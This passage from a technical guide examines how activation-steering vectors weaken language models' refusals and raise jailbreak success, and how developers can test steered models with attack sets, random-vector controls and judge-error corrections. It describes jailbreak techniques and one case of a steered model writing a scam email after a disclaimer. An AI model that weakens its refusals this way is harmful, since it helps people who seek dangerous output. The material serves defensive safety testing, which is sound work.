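The exception, Qwen 3B under prefix injection, is a weak counterexample because steering changed that model's attack success rate by only 1.4 points on average, so there was hardly any effect for the cosine to predict.

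A bigger weakness is that each line is based on very few vectors. The paper lists nine traits, and a correlation of 0.15 with the reported p-value of 0.696 is consistent with nine data points, but not eight or ten. With nine independent points, a correlation of −0.92 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.66 to −0.98. The relationship is still clear, but the estimate is much less precise than the table suggests.

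The nine points are probably not independent either. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that vectors for different personality traits were correlated. Li and colleagues' cosines fell into two groups, one opposing refusal and one aligned with it, so the fitted lines may partly reflect the difference between the groups. The cosine could then be good for identifying which group a vector belongs to but worse for ranking vectors within a group.

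The lines also differ too much for a developer to use a threshold from another model. Under prefix injection, γ₁ was −37 in Llama 7B and −125 in Qwen 7B, although the two models are about the same size. Within the Qwen family, it reached −181 at 14 billion parameters and −193 at 32 billion, and Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. Longer steering vectors could also explain the trend. The cosine doesn't depend on length, so longer vectors would produce a steeper line even if the model were no more sensitive. When fitting their corrections, Li and Kasneci halved the steering strength for Qwen 14B because its activations were larger at the steering layer. Fitting the line to α(v·r) instead of the cosine would help separate the two explanations.

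The ASR slope can miss a vector that makes a model easier to attack in both directions. In the follow-up, this often happened with Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over three traits, the success rate of one role-play attack rose by 13.8 points at a strength of 1.5 and by 19.0 points at −1.5. The slope calculated from these two increases is about −2, which looks slightly protective. No single cosine can predict both increases, because reversing the vector reverses the cosine's sign while the attack success rate still rises. A developer should therefore check the attack success rate at each strength the product will use.

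### The effect on false refusals

The overlap also affects how a model treats harmless requests. Li and colleagues compared the vectors at opposite ends of the range of overlap in the Qwen models. The models refused fewer harmless requests as they were steered more strongly with the self-awareness vector, which points against the refusal direction, and many more with the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which points along it. A vector that seems to improve safety may therefore only be making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

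A drop in false refusals after steering can be a sign that the model has also become easier to attack. At a strength of 1, Li and Kasneci's corrigibility vector lowered Llama 3.1 8B's false refusals by 5.6 points on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. It also raised the success rate of refusal suppression attacks by 46.5 points.

Stable false refusals do not show that a vector is safe. In the two Qwen models that Li and Kasneci tested, none of the three trait vectors changed false refusals on XSTest by more than 1.2 points at a strength of 1 or −1. At a strength of 1, the same vectors raised the average attack success rate by 10.5 points in Qwen 7B and 17.8 in Qwen 14B.

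### Removing the overlap

A correlation doesn't show whether the component along r causes the damage or only accompanies the cause. To test this, Li and colleagues removed the component from each steering vector, using the same subtraction that turned (−3, 4, 0) into (0, 4, 0), and left the model's own activations unchanged. If the component had caused the whole effect, the edited vectors should have barely changed the attack success rate.

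Most of the effect remained after removing the overlap. The average size of the change in attack success rate, whether up or down, across all vectors and strengths fell by 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in Qwen 3B. For Qwen 14B under prefix injection, it fell from 20.6 percentage points to 17.4.

This measure probably understates what the removal achieved. It counts both increases and decreases as positive, so small random changes add up instead of cancelling out. This problem matters most for plain requests, where the average effect was only 2 to 4 points to begin with, but it can hardly explain a remaining effect of 17 points.

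The follow-up found much the same. These figures are average attack success rates over three traits and seven conditions (plain requests and six attacks), with a steering strength of 1:

| Condition | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Steering with the original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Steering after removing the refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
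| Steering after removing a learned direction | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction undid 45% of the increase in Qwen 14B, but only 13% in Qwen 7B and 15% in Llama 3.1 8B.

Subtracting the overlap works when the overlap is the main problem. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) found that removing it from vectors deliberately built to oppose refusal undid about 82% of the added attack success. Ordinary language and formatting vectors had cosines with the refusal direction of only −0.10 to 0.10. With ordinary trait vectors, most of the damage must come from something else.

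### Why a strong correlation can go with a weak causal effect

A correlation measures how consistently two things vary together. It does not measure how much of one the other produces. Suppose that refusal depends equally on two perpendicular directions, r and s, and that three steering vectors of equal length all push against s four times as hard as against r:

| Vector | Push against r | Push against s | Total loss of safety margin | Loss after removing r |
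|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 12 | 15 | 12 |

The cosine with r predicts the total loss perfectly. But removing the vectors' component along r reduces the loss by only 20%, because the cosine mostly reflected the vectors' effect on s.

Li and colleagues' first explanation is of this kind. A vector made perpendicular to one refusal direction can still push against the others. These pushes would plausibly occur together, since a vector that makes a model more compliant in general could weaken several safety signals at once.

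The last row of the follow-up's table gives this some support. Li and Kasneci searched for the single direction whose removal from the steering vector best restored refusals without weakening the trait or causing false refusals, and used it in place of the standard refusal direction. Removing it brought the attack success rate close to the unsteered level in Llama and below that level in both Qwen models. The directions they found for different traits had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84 with one another, so the traits partly share whatever causes the damage.

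Success rates below the unsteered level also show that subtracting a learned direction can leave a vector that pushes towards refusal, rather than only removing a harmful component. For example, removing the component of (−3, 4, 0) along (−0.8, 0.6, 0) leaves (0.84, 1.12, 0), whose cosine with r = (1, 0, 0) is 0.6. The experiment shows that the standard refusal direction is the wrong one to remove from these vectors, but it doesn't establish that the learned direction is itself a second refusal direction.

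Li and colleagues' second explanation is that the edited vector has no component along r when it enters the model, but later layers may rebuild one that points along r or against it. This would fit Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that ablating one refusal direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) gives further evidence that vectors with modest cosines can act through nearly the same parts of a model. The researchers computed refusal vectors in three ways for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and the vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another. They then traced which connections between the model's components carried each vector's effect. About a tenth of the connections were enough to reproduce most of it, and the sets for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A set found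 with one vector also worked for the others, while a random set twice as large reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

Researchers have also seen later layers compensate when part of a model is removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews this "self-repair", including cases where backup attention heads become active after the main ones are disabled. The parallel with Li and colleagues' work is loose, because they removed part of a vector they had added to the model, whereas the self-repair experiments removed part of the model's own computation.

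Both explanations can be true, and Li and colleagues present them as complementary. A developer can get some idea of which matters more by steering with the edited vector and measuring r·h in every later layer, with and without steering. If steering lowers r·h in the later layers, the model is rebuilding the component that the edit removed, and editing the vector at one layer will not be enough to keep it out. If r·h stays the same and the model still refuses less, the damage comes through a direction that r does not capture, and the next things to compare with v are the harmfulness direction and the jailbreak vectors.

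## Why low overlap does not show that a fix is safe

A steering vector can make a model answer harmful requests even when it has almost no overlap with the refusal direction. A random vector can do the same if its norm is large enough. A cosine similarity near zero between a steering vector and the refusal direction therefore doesn't justify skipping tests of the steered model on harmful requests.

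### Steering with random vectors and harmless concepts

The main evidence comes from Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, a paper they revised in February 2026. They worked with open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, mainly from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon 3 families. To make a random vector v, they drew every entry from a normal distribution and scaled the result to length 1. They then added it at one layer to all tokens of the prompt and the answer, apart from special formatting tokens:

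h' = h + cμv

Here μ is the average length of the model's activations at that layer, so c gives the strength relative to a typical activation. Two of the larger tests used the middle layer, with c set to 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.5 for Qwen2.5 7B. Each used 1,000 random vectors and the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, with no jailbreak added.

A small reasoning model, Qwen3 8B, judged whether each answer was unsafe. It was told to count incoherent or repetitive answers as safe, so a model that steering had reduced to gibberish did not count as jailbroken. People then checked 100 answers the judge had called unsafe, one per request, and agreed with 94 of them. This check does not measure how many harmful answers the judge may have missed.

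Random steering raised the share of harmful requests that models answered from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model. The first version of the paper gave a range of 2% to 27%, which still circulates. In Llama 3.1 8B, 387 of the 1,000 random vectors made the model answer at least five of the 100 harmful requests, and in Qwen2.5 7B, 313 did.

The researchers also steered Llama 3.1 8B with vectors for recognisable concepts, taken from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that breaks an activation down into a few active features, and each feature's direction often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a programming language. Developers like to steer with these directions because they can see which concept they are strengthening.

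The concept vectors were about as harmful as the random ones. Of the 1,000 concept vectors tested, 353 broke at least five requests. The paper's abstract describes the two kinds as comparable, while its conclusion puts the concept vectors 1 to 4 percentage points higher. In the counts for Llama 3.1 8B, the concept vectors were slightly less harmful than the random ones, although the two tests used different layers for steering.

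Five requests out of 100 is a low threshold, because if every vector had the same 4% chance of breaking each request, about 37% of vectors would reach it by luck. The seven most effective concept vectors each broke between 25 and 35 requests, which is better evidence that some vectors are more dangerous than others. One highly effective vector represented "brand identity", which a reviewer would be unlikely to flag in a list of concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tried it at the default settings of a public steering service run by Goodfire, an interpretability company. The response contained a disclaimer that the model would not really write a scam email, followed by a scam email. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how often it happens at those settings.

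A vector that broke one request usually did not break others. The chance that it would also break a request from another category was low, and often close to the average for that category. This makes a short test unreliable. If a vector breaks exactly five of 100 requests, a test on ten of them chosen at random would miss it 58% of the time. Korznikov and colleagues also found that combining several random vectors could produce one that broke many more requests.

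### Why the push along the refusal direction is too small

The 30 most harmful concept vectors had an average cosine of 0.027 with the refusal direction. For the top seven, the cosines ranged from −0.022 to 0.024, which is within the range expected by chance in 4,096 dimensions. Four were positive and three negative, so some of these vectors pushed towards refusal and others away from it.

Steering moves an activation along the refusal direction by the strength times the cosine. For a vector 0.75 times as long as the activation, with a typical chance cosine of 0.016, that is

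0.75 × 0.016 = 0.012

or about 1.2% of the activation's length. Half of all random vectors would push in the direction that strengthens refusal. Even the most strongly aligned of 1,000 random vectors would have a cosine of only about 0.05, which gives a push of less than 4%.

Whether a 1.2% push is small depends on how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along the refusal direction. If that gap were a tenth of the activation's length, the push would cover about an eighth of it, which could be enough to make the model comply with a request it only just refuses. But it could hardly explain why hundreds of vectors made the model comply with five or more requests that it had refused without steering.

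Counting additional refusal directions does little to explain the results for random vectors. Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones of up to five dimensions. A random vector's typical cosine with a five-dimensional space is about √5 × 0.016, or 0.035, so the push would still be only 2.6%. Concept vectors are not random and could overlap with a refusal direction that nobody measured, so the random vectors are stronger evidence.

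The poor transfer between requests supports the same conclusion. If vectors worked by lowering a single refusal score, those that lowered it most would break the hardest requests and nearly all the easier ones. Korznikov and colleagues found that vectors that broke requests in hard categories were only slightly more likely to break easier ones.

### How the cosine can still predict harm

This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that the cosine predicted which trait vectors made jailbreaks easier. Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things.

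Reversing a steering vector reverses part of its effect on the attack success rate (ASR) and leaves the rest unchanged:

part that reverses = [ASR(αv) − ASR(−αv)] / 2

part that does not = [ASR(αv) + ASR(−αv)] / 2 − ASR(0)

The cosine also changes sign when the vector is reversed, so a straight line fitted to it can capture only the part of the effect that changes sign too. The ASR slope that Li and colleagues tried to predict consists entirely of that part. The other study measured the average over random vectors. Because v and −v are equally likely, the parts that change sign cancel, and the average consists almost entirely of the part that stays the same, which the cosine cannot predict.

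Either part can be large in practice. For the role-play attack that worked better on Llama 3.1 8B whichever way Li and Kasneci steered, the part that does not reverse was 16.4 points, and the part that does was only 2.6. By contrast, a trait vector's effect on its own trait can reverse almost completely. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3 14B against sycophancy, and the score for the intended behaviour rose by 4.23. Reversing the vector lowered it by 3.90. A model that refuses almost every harmful request has little room to refuse more, so disturbances in any direction will mostly reduce refusals.

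Li and colleagues compared vectors that clearly opposed the refusal direction with vectors that clearly supported it. The harmful concept vectors all had cosines near zero, a range so narrow that the study's fitted lines predict almost no difference in attack success. On plain requests, the lines for the three 7-billion-parameter models predict that lowering the cosine by 0.022 adds between 0.4 and 1.1 points to the attack success rate per unit of steering strength. That is far too little to explain vectors that succeeded on 25 to 35 requests out of 100.

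Luo and colleagues' experiment shows how much this range depends on the kind of vector. The cosines between their fully random vectors and the anti-sycophancy vector had a standard deviation of only 0.014. The standard deviation rose to 0.34 when they drew random vectors from the eight directions in which the model's activations varied most. It was 0.58 when they rebuilt the steering vector from its own training pairs, swapping the positive and negative examples in about half of the pairs, chosen at random. For these rebuilt vectors, the cosine predicted the effect on behaviour very well, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Vectors for traits such as sycophancy come from the same sort of data about how an assistant answers, so they can easily overlap substantially with refusal, while a vector for an arbitrary concept such as brand identity may not.

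Differences in steering strength probably contribute too, but the published figures don't allow a direct comparison. Li and colleagues multiplied each trait vector by up to 1.5 without first normalizing its length. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that the lengths of such vectors differ widely between datasets, even when the individual activation differences have similar lengths. When those differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, and their average is short. A multiplier of 1.5 may therefore change the activations much more for one trait than for another.

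Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, avoided this problem by measuring strength relative to the activation:

η = |αv| / (average length of the activations at that layer)

In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Raj steered towards one of seven behaviours, including refusal, and measured the effect on the other six. With η fixed at 0.2, the cosine between two behaviours' vectors had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of steering towards one on the other. The cosine gave some indication of whether the second behaviour would increase or decrease, but its size was almost unrelated to the size of the change (a correlation of 0.04). Gentler steering alone therefore does not make the cosine a good predictor. However, Raj measured the probabilities of two fixed answers, which differs from a jailbreak test, and most of the effects were tiny.

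### What later layers may do

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the vectors interfere with non-linear processing in the model. They did not trace how, but one possible contribution follows from the way these models are built. Llama and Qwen models rescale each activation to a standard length before the attention and MLP parts read it. Suppose an activation has length 1 and steering adds a perpendicular vector of length 0.75. The sum has length

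√(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25

Rescaling then shrinks every component of the original activation to 80% (1/1.25) of its former size. The refusal signal becomes a fifth weaker even though the vector does not overlap with it. That loss is much larger than the 1.2% push, and it is the same for v and −v. At Raj's strength of 0.2, the loss would be only about 2%, so this mechanism would matter mostly under strong steering.

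Dilution can't fully explain why one random vector breaks a request and another of the same length does not, because it affects both almost equally. Something more specific must happen when later layers combine the vector with a particular request. Wollschläger and colleagues found that perpendicular refusal directions still affect each other in later layers, which makes this plausible but doesn't identify the mechanism here.

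To test this directly, researchers could steer one model with trait vectors and random vectors, in both directions and at several values of η. If the account above is right, the cosine should predict the part of the effect that reverses when the steering direction is reversed, and the rest should grow with η regardless of the cosine.

### What a developer can conclude from the cosine

If the cosine is well below zero, beyond what chance would produce, steering will probably make attacks easier. The developer should reject or repair the vector unless jailbreak tests show that it doesn't. A cosine well above zero suggests that the vector will strengthen refusal, possibly of harmless requests too, but a strong vector of this kind can still cause failures on some requests.

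A cosine near zero shows only that the vector does not push directly along the refusal direction at the layer where the developer adds it. The vector may still weaken refusal through another direction, because of its large magnitude, or through its effects on later layers. It therefore needs the same tests on harmful requests as a vector with a large cosine.

### Adding a random-vector control

Every steering test should also include random vectors, because they show how much of the damage comes from disturbing the model at all. The developer adds random vectors of the same length as the fix, at the same layer and tokens, and uses the same requests and judge. If the fix raises the attack success rate by 10 points and random vectors raise it by 9 on average, changing the fix's direction will probably achieve little, and the developer should try a lower strength. If random vectors raise it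 by only 1 point, the fix's direction is causing most of the harm, and it is worth comparing that direction with the features that attacks change. Doing no more damage than random vectors doesn't justify releasing the fix, because users will still get the steered model.

The spread of the random results matters as much as their average. Raj compared steering vectors with random vectors of equal length. On average, the random vectors barely changed the intended behaviour, because increases and decreases cancelled out. A single random vector can still have a large effect. In Luo and colleagues' test, one random vector in twenty had more than half the effect of the real anti-sycophancy vector.

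A model can be much more sensitive in some directions than in others, so vectors of equal length can disturb it by different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted each vector's strength until it changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral prompts by about the same amount. They measured that change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Controls matched this way show whether the fix is more harmful than other vectors that change ordinary output as much. Equal-length controls are still useful because they show what a disturbance of that size does, so a developer with enough resources should run both.

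Twenty random vectors are enough to reveal a large general effect, but not to show convincingly that a fix is worse than chance. Even if the fix does more damage than all B random vectors, the p-value can be no smaller than 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 vectors. Luo and colleagues found that 100 vectors were too few for their threshold of 0.01 because they had to correct for using three kinds of control, so they raised the number to 320.

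## Testing the fixed model against jailbreaks

The developer has to send harmful requests to the model with and without the fix and compare the answers, because comparing vectors cannot settle whether the fixed model will answer a jailbreak. Every kind of fix needs this test, even steering a model to write its answers in a data format such as JSON.

The comparison needs harmless requests, plain harmful requests, and harmful requests inside jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé's study of steering against over-refusal provides the best evidence that a developer cannot leave out the jailbreaks.

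### General, control and robust specificity

Goyal and Daumé call a fix specific if it changes only the behaviour the developer wanted to change. General specificity means that unrelated abilities survive, which they measured with fluency, general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Control specificity means that closely related behaviour survives, so a model fixed for over-refusal should still refuse plain harmful requests. Robust specificity means that the model also keeps refusing those requests when someone attacks it. Of the dozen earlier steering papers they reviewed, most had tested general specificity, two had at least partly tested control specificity, and none had tested robust specificity.

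The tests applied five steering methods to four open-weight chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B). Difference in means subtracts one group's average activation from another's. A linear probe uses the weights of a classifier trained to tell the groups apart. A supervised steering vector is trained directly to make the desired answers more likely, and ReFT-r1 combines that training goal with the probe's. Partial orthogonalisation tries to separate false refusals from justified ones before removing the direction for false refusals.

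The attacked condition used 2,500 requests, made by putting each of 25 jailbreak prompts in front of each of 100 harmful requests. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, scored the answers. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Compliance is the share of harmless requests that sound alarming that the model answered, measured on two benchmarks. A safety score of 1 would mean no harmful answers.

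| Method | Compliance, PHTest | Compliance, OR-Bench | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, jailbroken requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Difference in means | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.30 |

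Safety on plain harmful requests stayed close to 0.97, except with the linear probe. Under jailbreaks, safety fell from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36, so the attack success rate rose from 45% to between 64% and 75%. The paper describes this as a drop of "35%-55%". Those percentages are relative to the starting value (0.19/0.55 and 0.30/0.55), whereas a drop of 55 percentage points would have left safety at zero.

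Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, though usually by less than in Llama 3.1 8B. The falls ranged from 0.05 to 0.18 in Qwen, 0.10 to 0.16 in Gemma, and 0.08 to 0.15 in Llama 3.2 3B. Testing Llama 3.2 3B on plain harmful requests would have given some warning, because three of the methods also lowered safety on those requests by 0.07 or 0.08. Capability tests would have given almost no warning, since the only significant loss of general ability came from the supervised steering vector in Qwen, where the MMLU score fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

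Goyal and Daumé note that the methods that most reduced over-refusal were often the ones that most weakened jailbreak resistance. But a method can weaken jailbreak resistance without reducing over-refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the supervised steering vector made over-refusal on OR-Bench much worse and also lowered safety under attack by 0.19.

### Why testing plain harmful requests was not enough

For the results above, Goyal and Daumé had already taken an obvious precaution. They included harmful requests paired with refusals among the examples of desired behaviour, so that the model would keep refusing such requests. Partial orthogonalisation has a similar safeguard built in. When they left the harmful requests out, the other four methods lowered Llama 3.1 8B's safety under jailbreaks by 0.27 to 0.32, which is not much worse than with the requests included.

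Including the harmful examples did reduce the supervised steering vector's damage under attack in all four models, from 0.32 to 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B. But it also made the vector a worse fix. The vector raised compliance on OR-Bench by 0.32 without the harmful examples and lowered it by 0.21 with them.

A plot of Qwen's activations suggests why the precaution achieved so little. Goyal and Daumé took the activations at the last token in layer 20 and projected them onto the two directions in which they varied most. Harmful requests with a jailbreak in front lay much closer to the harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A vector that pushes the model to comply in the harmless region will therefore also push it to comply with jailbroken requests, however well its training examples protect the plain ones. The jailbreak removes most of a request's safety margin before the steering reduces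 it further. The plot fits their results but doesn't prove this explanation, because it shows only two of several thousand dimensions and Goyal and Daumé did not test whether moving the activations back would restore refusal.

The same pattern appeared in a fix unrelated to refusal. Language models sometimes ignore a document in the prompt and answer from memory, so the researchers steered them to rely on the document. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 0.35 to between 0.52 and 0.57 when the document contradicted the model's memory, and stayed close to its original 0.49 when there was no document. But accuracy fell from 0.46 to between 0.21 and 0.25 when the prompt contained a related but irrelevant passage, such as one about the 1996 basketball champions for a question about 1994. The steering had made the model rely more on whatever text was in the prompt. The other three models also did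 worse with irrelevant passages, so developers should test any fix on misleading versions of the inputs it affects.

### Running the comparison

The simplest version of the test runs a fixed set of attacks on both models. A current example is *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The researchers sent 264 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of harm to eight open-weight models, first plain and then inside known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. Role-play prompts, fixed templates, and prompts that put the request inside some other structure worked best. Models with up to 31 billion parameters lost about 21 points of safety on average, far more than the larger ones, but only three models were that small. Jailbreaks may therefore affect large models less than Goyal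 and Daumé's results suggest, though the benchmark did not test fixes.

Maple and colleagues report the difference between a model's safety on plain and on attacked requests, which they call the resilience gap. The gap measures one model's robustness well, but it is a poor measure of a fix's effect. With the linear probe, Llama 3.1 8B's gap grew by 0.20, from 0.42 (0.97 − 0.55) to 0.62 (0.87 − 0.25), although safety under attack fell by 0.30. The gap understated the damage by a third because the fix also weakened refusals of plain requests. It is better to compare the original and fixed models directly on attacked requests.

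The attack set should include the attacks used to compute the jailbreak vectors, since those cover both refusal and harmfulness. Harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks are also worth testing. Three of the larger models in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, possibly because they refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. If a fixed model refuses a harmless question inside a role-play template, its good score may depend on recognising the template, and a new template could defeat the fix.

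A static set of attacks only tests the model against attacks written for a different model. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) point out in *JailbreakBench* that attacks transferred from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate against a defended one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates for most of the 12 had originally been reported as near zero. So the developer should also run attacks that search for a working prompt, such as PAIR, against the fixed model. For a fair comparison, the developer should run a separate search against the original model with the same number of queries. Otherwise the fix will look harmful just because the attacker worked harder on the fixed model.

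The number of attempts per request has a large effect on the result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose a fix raises p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 1% to 2% on every request. A test with one attempt per request would almost certainly miss this, but with 50 attempts the success rate rises from 39% to 64%. Chouldechova and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama 2 7B to 83% of one published set of requests just by sampling 50 answers to each unmodified request at a very high temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random. They also found that many requests in the set were not really harmful. A developer whose users can retry freely should report results for one attempt and for many, using the product's own temperature and system prompt.

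The developer should also test steering at several strengths. For each model and method, Goyal and Daumé chose the strength that best separated compliance with harmless requests from compliance with plain harmful ones. They did not consider jailbreaks in this choice, so a weaker setting might have kept much of the benefit with less damage. The developer can plot over-refusal and attack success against strength, from zero to the highest setting the product allows. The developer should then confirm the chosen strength on requests and attacks not used to choose it, because the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is.

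*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also compares two samples of answers from the same model, where any difference must be noise. The same check can be applied to a fix by running the original model through the full test twice. If the two runs differ by 5 points, a 5-point change after the fix means little.

### How many requests the test needs

Suppose an attack works on 4% of requests before a fix and 8% after it. The attack success rate has doubled, which most developers would want to know. With separate samples of requests for the two models, the number needed per model is approximately

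n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, or the chance of detecting a real rise of this size, at 80%. With p₁ = 0.04 and p₂ = 0.08, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0736) / 0.0016 ≈ 550

A benchmark of 100 requests, such as JailbreakBench, would detect this rise only about one time in five. With 100 requests per model, the rate would have to rise from 4% to about 16% to give an 80% chance of detection. "No significant change" on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a fix is safe.

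Sending the same requests to both models usually reduces the number needed, because some requests are hard for any attacker and others are easy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each request instead of comparing two averages. Let b be the share of requests that only the fixed model answers and c the share that only the original answers. The rise is b − c, and the term in square brackets above becomes

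b + c − (b − c)²

How much this helps depends on how many of the original model's failures recur in the fixed model:

| Original failures that recur | b | c | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 4% | 0% | 190 |
| Half of them | 6% | 2% | 385 |
| No more than chance | 7.7% | 3.7% | 550 |

In the best case the formula is slightly optimistic, because so few requests change outcome. An exact test on those requests needs about 200.

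Sampling several answers to each request also helps. In Miller's invented example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. But counting ten answers to one question as ten separate questions makes the result look far more precise than it is.

Goyal and Daumé's 2,500 attacked requests also aren't independent, because they combine the same 25 jailbreaks with the same 100 harmful requests. If a fix helps one jailbreak, it will probably do so on many of the requests. If the changes on two requests with the same jailbreak have a correlation of only 0.1, the variance of the average is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as large as for independent results, so the 2,500 requests carry about as much information as 230 independent ones. The falls of 0.19 to 0.30 are large enough to stand out from this extra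 noise, but a change of two or three points might not be. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error on one reading test three times as large. A developer can account for this by resampling whole jailbreaks, with all their requests, when calculating the uncertainty.

### Errors by the judge

The calculations so far assume that the judge is always right. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what happens when it isn't:

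measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true attack success rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers the judge flags, and FPR is the share of safe answers it flags by mistake. If both rates stay the same after the fix, the measured change is the true change multiplied by TPR − FPR. Judging errors then make the damage look smaller, but they don't produce a measured change when α hasn't changed.

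Chao and colleagues compared Llama Guard 2 with expert labels on 300 answers. It wrongly flagged 13.2% of the safe answers and missed 10.9% of the harmful ones. With those error rates, a true rise in harmful answers from 4% to 8% would appear as a rise from 16.2% to 19.3%. Detecting it with separate samples would take about 2,500 requests per model, instead of 550 with error-free labels. But error rates depend on the kind of answer. In Goyal and Daumé's test, Llama Guard 2 flagged only about 3% of the unsteered Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain harmful requests, so its false positive rate there must have been far below 13%.

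A fix that changes how the model writes can also change the judge's error rates, so the comparison can be wrong even when the same judge scores both models. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge misses harmful answers from one system and wrongly flags safe ones from the other. In practice, *MultiBreak* (2026) found that Llama Guard agreed with people on 93% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers but only 77% of DeepSeek-7B's.

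Judge error seems unlikely to explain Goyal and Daumé's result, but it can't be ruled out. If Llama Guard 2's error rates were the same before and after steering, and matched those Chao and colleagues measured, the true attack success rate in Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 42% to between 67% and 81%, a larger rise than the one measured. For error alone to explain even the smallest measured rise, the false positive rate would have had to jump from 13% to 46%.

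For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) had people check 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and by their counts only 1,437 were. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance. This test is harsh because it leaves out the easy refusals that make up much of an ordinary run. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports 92.3% accuracy for the best judge on a more ordinary set. On a second set without refusals, JailbreakBench's judge was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged were harmful, so about a third of the successful attacks it reported were mistakes.

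Attacks that make many attempts are especially prone to false alarms, since each attempt is another chance for a judge to flag a harmless answer by mistake. When Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms in one comparison, the attack with the highest measured success rate dropped to the lowest. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because the judges often made the same mistakes.

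Some human checking is therefore necessary. In a paired test, only requests on which the judge gave the two models different verdicts affect the measured difference, so people should read those pairs of answers first, without knowing which model wrote which. They should then read a random sample of the remaining pairs, including answers the judge called safe, because a judge that misses harmful answers from the fixed model will hide damage caused by the fix.

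### Attacks outside the test

If an attack fails on all 100 requests, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. This limit applies only to that attack and to requests like those in the test. The MLCommons benchmark covers only single text prompts, so a developer whose product allows multi-turn conversations, images or tool use has to add tests for attacks that involve them.

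Holding back whole families of attacks until the final test gives some idea of how well a result will carry over to new attacks. For example, a developer might adjust the fix using role-play and template attacks, and keep PAIR and coding attacks for the final test. Goyal and Daumé warn that tuning a steering vector or its strength on jailbreaks may not protect against new ones. A fixed model that does well on the attacks used for tuning and badly on the others has this problem.

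New jailbreaks will appear after release, so the developer should keep the original model, the judge and the exact settings. They can then run each new attack on both models and tell whether the fix made the attack more effective.

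## Checking whether a fix changes the first words of an answer

The first few words of a chat model's answer often determine whether it refuses. If a fix makes a compliant opening even slightly more likely, an attacker who keeps trying can gain a lot. A developer can check for this by comparing how likely each possible opening is in the original and fixed models. This takes much less work than a full jailbreak test and can help explain a bad result, but it misses some kinds of damage.

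### Why the opening matters

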